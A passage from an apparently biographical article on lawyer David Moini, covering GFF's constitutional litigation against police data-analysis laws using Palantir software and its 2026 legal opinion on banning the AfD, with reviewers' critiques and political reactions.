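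The governments also argued that the technology could not do everything the complainants feared and that the police used it cautiously. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the law's wording counts, not the current software or the good intentions of its users. Hamburg had replaced "data analysis" with "data interpretation" to show that it did not want self-learning systems, but the judges found no real difference between the terms. The focus on wording is probably the most far-reaching part of the judgment, because a supplier can add functions to a program without any change in the law.

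### The orders of 16 February 2023 and Moini's part

The court declared Hamburg's precautionary power void because the police there had no plans to use it soon. It let Hesse's stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest. Until then, the police in Hesse could use the power only if specific facts led them to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, and if they expected similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to explain this in writing each time and could not use data from phone tapping, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive measures.

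The complaints failed except against the precautionary power, because the judges found that the complainants had not sufficiently shown how the other provisions might violate their rights. The judges therefore did not decide whether the laws provided enough transparency or safeguards for artificial intelligence, and the power to use the software against an existing danger remained in place. Hesse and Hamburg each had to refund two-thirds of the complainants' necessary costs.

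Moini's formal role was small. The judgment names him as the representative of one of the six Hamburg complainants. The law professor Sebastian Golla represented all six and wrote the complaint, while Lincoln and the criminal law professor Tobias Singelnstein acted in the Hesse case. As head of the legal team, Moini presumably had a say in the strategy, but these colleagues deserve at least as much credit for the victory.

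After the judgment, Moini said the court had denied the police an unhindered look into the crystal ball. He thought this important because the automation of police work had only just begun. His metaphor describes what the statutes permitted better than what the police did in Hesse, where the court noted that they had not used the more far-reaching possibilities.

### More Palantir laws

Moini was right that automation had only begun. It continued after the judgment, which set out what a valid law would need, and some legislatures began work on such laws. On the day of the ruling, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, announced a legal basis for his state's own Palantir system, VeRA, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

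GFF went back to court over several of these laws, according to its *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. Hesse amended its statute in 2023, and GFF filed a new complaint in June 2024 because it believes the legislature left essential rules to the police. The dispute is partly over how to read the judgment, which allows authorities to settle technical details but requires parliament to set the basic limits on data and methods.

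GFF filed a complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's police data-mining law in October 2022. The state rewrote the law extensively in late 2025, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear the complaint in February 2026. The state's police are still allowed to use Gotham. GFF can reasonably claim that its pressure helped tighten the law, but anyone who hoped the courts would remove the software will see this as a defeat.

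GFF filed its complaint against Bavaria on 23 July 2025, with the support of the Chaos Computer Club. GFF says that the Bavarian police used VeRA for at least a year without a legal basis, and that the state created one only after data protection officials complained. It also objects that the new law lets the police use the software before any danger exists and does not adequately protect people against errors or discrimination. The complaints against Bavaria and Hesse's amended law are still pending.

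Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at GFF, now speaks for it on these cases. She told heise online, in *Police Data Analysis*, that people end up in police databases "quite quickly", and that with complex systems nobody can trace how the computer arrived at a connection. At the Berlin conference re:publica in 2026, she and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club gave a talk, *Always more Palantir laws*, on the spread of such legislation.

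GFF's next target is a federal surveillance package that the German government is planning. In December 2026 GFF was seeking 50,000 euros in donations to prepare a constitutional complaint, and it wants to start work in January 2027 (*Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!*, 2026). According to GFF, the package would let the police use AI to compare the faces of suspects, witnesses and even victims with photos on the internet, train AI on sensitive police data, and link police databases, possibly with Palantir's software.

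Face matching brings back the problem of false matches on a larger scale. If a program compares one face with a billion photos and wrongly matches one in a million, it returns about a thousand wrong pictures. GFF gives the example of someone who merely resembles a wanted person in a holiday photo and then finds the police at the door with a search warrant. Training AI on police data again raises the question of whether police may use data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, because victims and witnesses gave their details to help solve a crime, not to improve a program.

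Lincoln signed the appeal as Legal Director. According to the 2025 annual report, Jürgen Bering heads GFF's work on digital freedom and Görlitz coordinates cases in his team. Moini had moved to work on the AfD opinion before GFF filed the Bavarian complaint.

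## The AfD opinion and the reported move to a law firm, 2025 to 2026

On 25 June 2026 GFF published its opinion, in which Moini's team concluded that the AfD is unconstitutional. Moini had spoken about banning the party before work on the opinion began. In March 2025 a committee of Berlin's state parliament heard him as an expert (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll VerfSch 19/31*, 2025).

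### How Germany bans a party

Under Article 21 of the Basic Law, a party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to impair or abolish the "free democratic basic order", or to endanger the existence of the Federal Republic. Only the Bundestag, the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) and the federal government can apply for a ban on a nationwide party, and none of them has to. The law professor Möllers notes in *Stellungnahme zum Gutachten der Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte zu den Aussichten eines Parteiverbotsverfahrens* that the Basic Law deliberately leaves this choice to political judgement, even when a party meets the test.

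Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide whether to ban a party, so that a government cannot remove its rivals by administrative order. Six of the eight judges on the responsible panel must agree. Strictly speaking, the judges establish that a party is unconstitutional rather than ban it, as the lawyers' association RAV (2026) explains. The party's dissolution follows from that finding. The judges can also limit the finding to part of a party.

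The Federal Constitutional Court has banned only two parties, the neo-Nazi Sozialistische Reichspartei in 1952 and the Communist Party in 1956. Schönberger (2026), in *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten zur Bewertung des Gutachtens „Ist die Alternative für Deutschland verfassungswidrig?“*, traces how the test for a ban has changed since. In 1956 the court held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success. In 2017, in a case against the far-right NPD, the judges required weighty indications that success was at least possible, and they did not ban the NPD because it was too weak. They also reduced the free democratic basic order to human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

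The AfD could hardly claim to be weak. It had up to 29 per cent support nationwide in some polls in June 2026, according to *German lawyers* (2026), a report by Germany's international broadcaster, DW.

### Three million items in 13 months

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte says in *Nach einem Jahr Prüfung ist unser Gutachten fertig* that four lawyers, a sociologist, an ethnologist, a data analyst and a research specialist wrote the opinion over 13 months, with help from trainees and volunteers. It also says that more than 20,000 private donors gave almost a million euros for the work.

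The team used only public sources. It gathered 3,060,680 items: 2,928,163 social media posts by the party and its representatives (almost 96 per cent of the total), 69,838 documents from state parliaments, 7,707 from the Bundestag and 54,972 AfD press releases. GFF says it analysed the items individually, but eight people would each have had to read well over a thousand per working day, so the team must have used software for much of the sifting. DW reports that the team used the AI model Claude Opus to analyse some officials' statements and that a human checked the results.

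According to Möllers, the team weighted each statement by the speaker's importance in the party and by whether the party approved, tolerated, criticised or punished it. Statements alone do not show what a party wants, so the team also looked for concrete measures that the party proposed and for an ideology that those measures fitted.

Before German courts punish a speaker for an ambiguous statement, they must rule out harmless readings of it. GFF's lawyers argued that this protection applies only in part in a ban case, because the statement is only evidence of the party's plans and the legal consequences fall on the party. Schönberger considers this middle course well defensible and points out that the court has never had to deal with the problem, since the parties in its earlier cases did not use ambiguity deliberately.

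Published page counts for the opinion differ. GFF gives about 1,500 pages. Schmitz's hostile article gives 1,675, as does Rath (2026) in *Gutachten zu möglichem AfD-Verbotsantrag*, a report in the newspaper taz on the day of publication. Möllers, who worked from a version dated 24 May, counted a little over 1,400. Schönberger's copy still lacked the bibliography, so later additions may explain part of the difference. GFF also counts eight experts and lists their professions. Schmitz's figure of twelve is less well supported, and he may have included helpers or the outside reviewers.

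### What Moini's team concluded

On democracy, the team found that the AfD wants to prosecute political opponents and already intimidates them. DW reports two of the team's examples. In 2019 Alice Weidel, now the party's co-leader, promised to personally make sure that Angela Merkel ended up in court. In 2022 the AfD member of parliament Stephan Brandner said that a "feisty" justice minister and prosecutor would one day take on Merkel and her successor, Olaf Scholz.

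Calling for a prosecution is not undemocratic in itself, since politicians do commit crimes. But Moini argues that these demands target lawful decisions on migration, the pandemic, nuclear power and Ukraine rather than suspected offences. He traces them to an ideology that treats opponents as traitors.

The team named four groups whose human dignity the AfD would violate if it came to power: Germans with a family history of migration, Muslims, people seeking protection, and trans and non-binary people. Moini stressed that an ethnic idea of the German people was decisive only because the party intended to put it into practice.

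The team also found that the party has a strategy and the means to reach its aims. Moini said at the presentation that an application would therefore probably succeed. GFF itself does not demand a ban. Rath reports that board member Dana-Sophia Valentiner told journalists GFF had only supplied the scholarly basis.

The team concluded that several accusations did not meet its own test. It did not find that the AfD endangers the existence of the Federal Republic. Its chapter on antisemitism runs to almost 140 pages, but Jews are not among the four groups. GFF also explains that the party's hostile and contemptuous remarks about disabled people do not amount to an overall plan with concrete measures.

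### Moini and the domestic intelligence service

A day after the publication, Moini criticised the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, the federal domestic intelligence service, according to *GFF-Gutachter bemängelt Verfassungsschutz-Prüfung der AfD*. GFF itself complains that the service gathered evidence without strict criteria, so that much of it has no bearing on a ban, and that it left out parliamentary documents and the party's state branches.

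Möllers supports the comparison, rating GFF's work clearly higher in both evidence and reasoning. He had said in earlier lectures that the service's material would not justify a ban. But the service was addressing whether it may classify the AfD as confirmed right-wing extremist, which is a different question. In February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne barred it from doing so until the main proceedings end, according to Junge Welt's *AfD gewinnt in Eilverfahren um Einstufung als »rechtsextrem«* (2026). That order could still be appealed. Möllers warns against reading much into such rulings, because the administrative courts and the Federal Constitutional Court apply different tests.

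### Two reviewers who disagree about human dignity

GFF commissioned Möllers and Schönberger to check the opinion. Möllers had represented the Bundesrat in the failed case against the NPD and later helped win the case that cut off the party's state funding. Schönberger says at the start of her review that she is deeply sceptical of party bans. Both found that the team had worked with an open mind, but they disagree on the result.

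| Finding | Schönberger | Möllers |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of political opponents | Convincing | Well defensible |
| Germans with a family history of migration | Not sufficiently shown | Well defensible |
| Muslims | Not sufficiently shown | Less clear than GFF believes |
| People seeking protection | Convincing only for two demands by state branches | Well defensible |
| Sexual and gender minorities | No separate discussion; rejects GFF's general test | Less clear than GFF believes |

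GFF and Möllers disagree mainly about when discrimination becomes an attack on human dignity. GFF's test requires that the state treat people worse because of a trait they can hardly change, that the harm be especially serious, and that there be no justification. Möllers thinks only the seriousness of the harm helps much in deciding the question, but he accepts that several grave measures against one group can together violate dignity.

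Schönberger argues that this counts the wrong things, because human dignity in Article 21 protects the structure of the state. For her, the question is whether a party wants to give a whole group a lower legal status. In the NPD case, the judges found that the party planned to exclude all ethnic non-Germans and strip them of most of their rights. In her view, the AfD's proposals on headscarves, minarets, the call to prayer and the language of sermons would gravely violate religious freedom and be unconstitutional, but they do not yet amount to a lower legal status for Muslims.

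She does see such an exclusion in two demands. The AfD in Brandenburg wanted public events closed to asylum seekers, recognised refugees and people under an enforceable duty to leave the country, and the party in Saxony-Anhalt called for separate school classes for refugee children. But each demand came from a single state branch, so it is weak evidence against the national party.

Her objection would rule out much of the opinion, since human dignity fills more than 800 pages and democracy only a little over 100, but the conclusion may still stand. Moini argues that a party opposes the whole order if it opposes any one of the three elements, and the 2017 judgment supports him. Schönberger, who is critical of bans, finds the evidence on democracy so extensive that she regards the suppression of opponents as a defining feature of the AfD.

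The party's programme offers little support for that route. Before reading the opinion, Möllers had said that the federal programme contains nothing thoroughly hostile to the constitution, which would make a case harder than the one against the NPD. Schönberger replies, in effect, that the persecution of opponents should not be expected to appear in a manifesto, because it is a means of politics and not a policy. The judges would still have to decide how much of the talk of persecution is campaign rhetoric.

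Möllers assumed without checking that GFF had reported the statements correctly, and Schönberger could not follow up every reference. She also criticised the chapters on the party's history and inner circles for relying too heavily on press reports. GFF says that both reviewers confirmed its strict scholarly standards, which overstates her verdict on those chapters.

### The AfD's answer and the scholarly dispute

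Weidel dismissed the opinion as AI-generated and its allegations as "completely far-fetched", DW reports. The human check addresses part of this criticism, as does the fact that the statements are public, so anyone can look for false or distorted quotations. But if the software overlooked moderate statements, the overall picture could be wrong even if every quotation is genuine.

In a July 2025 leaflet on the intelligence services, AfD (2025) had already rejected the charge that it works against the free democratic order and said that surveillance serves to pressure opposition parties.

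The criminal law scholars Elisa Hoven, Marco Vöhringer and Frauke Rostalski criticised the opinion in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* in June and July 2026. The doctoral student Bernhard Stüer defended it in Verfassungsblog's *Zurück zur Sache* (2026). He conceded that criticism of individual arguments was certainly justified but rejected most of their criticisms. Two days later, in Verfassungsblog's *Zurück zur Sache?* (2026), the critics answered that he had misstated several of their points.

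Moini's "probably" is also hard to test. Schönberger calls any such opinion a forecast of what one court will do, and that court has ruled on the substance of cases against only three parties in more than seventy years. Koch (2026) likewise holds in *Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* that nobody can predict the outcome with complete certainty.

### Why nobody has to apply

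Even with a sound legal case, politicians would still have to decide whether to apply for a ban. In January 2025 only 124 of the Bundestag's 733 members supported an application, DW reports, while the conservative CDU and many Social Democrats opposed one. A poll from May 2026, a month before GFF published its opinion, found 47 per cent of respondents against a ban and 38 per cent in favour, according to Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*.

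Schönberger gives the most substantial reasons for hesitating. She argues that a ban is an authoritarian instrument and that a democracy may damage itself by using it. Nobody knows what millions of AfD voters would do after a ban, but she thinks many would turn further away from the state instead of returning to other parties. She points to Turkey, where a ban on the Islamist Welfare Party in 1998 did not stop one of its leading figures, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, from becoming president and moving the country towards authoritarian rule. She concedes that this does not prove cause and effect.

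Supporters reply that a ban has a narrower purpose. In a paper of February 2026, RAV argued that a ban is meant to avert a danger and need not remove the causes of a party's success. This is a fair answer to people who expect a ban to win voters back, but it does not address the fear that a ban could increase the danger. In an open letter of 20 July, RAV said that GFF's work had refuted the claim that too little was known. This endorsement was unsurprising, since RAV had helped GFF raise money for the opinion. According to the Bundestag's lobby register, the campaign counted 525 jurists behind its demand for proceedings.

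Conservative resistance to banning the AfD may be weakening. In September 2026 Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, called for a working group to examine a ban. The AfD's press release *Stefan Möller* (2026) attributed his call to nervousness about the party's successes.

No source shows that any of the three bodies had applied by December 2026. The latest direct evidence is from 27 September, when Tiaden and Hantzschmann still wrote of "possible" proceedings in *Warum Kerkeling und Maaßen über ein AfD-Verbot sprechen* (2026), ahead of a hearing in Thuringia's parliament. The matter had become more urgent by 19 November, when the AfD was close enough to power in Saxony-Anhalt for Deutschlandfunk Kultur's *Gegen die Machtpläne der AfD* (2026) to discuss how society might resist an AfD government there.

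### His reported partnership

Moini kept presenting the opinion after its release. Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Ist die AfD verfassungswidrig?* (2026) announced a public discussion on 8 July with Moini, the former constitutional judge Susanne Baer and others. In September, GFF's page on the opinion still listed him as Legal Director.

Schmitz is the only source for Moini's reported move to Quadflieg Moini on 1 October, and neither the firm nor GFF has confirmed it. Schmitz wants to see Moini's work defeated, but he has no obvious motive to invent a new job for him, and the firm's name is consistent with the report. The jibe in his headline that Moini is now cashing in is not evidence of Moini's reasons.

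Moini's field of practice at the firm and any continuing role at GFF are unknown. GFF has not named a successor and may not need one, because Sarah Lincoln already shared the title of Legal Director with him.
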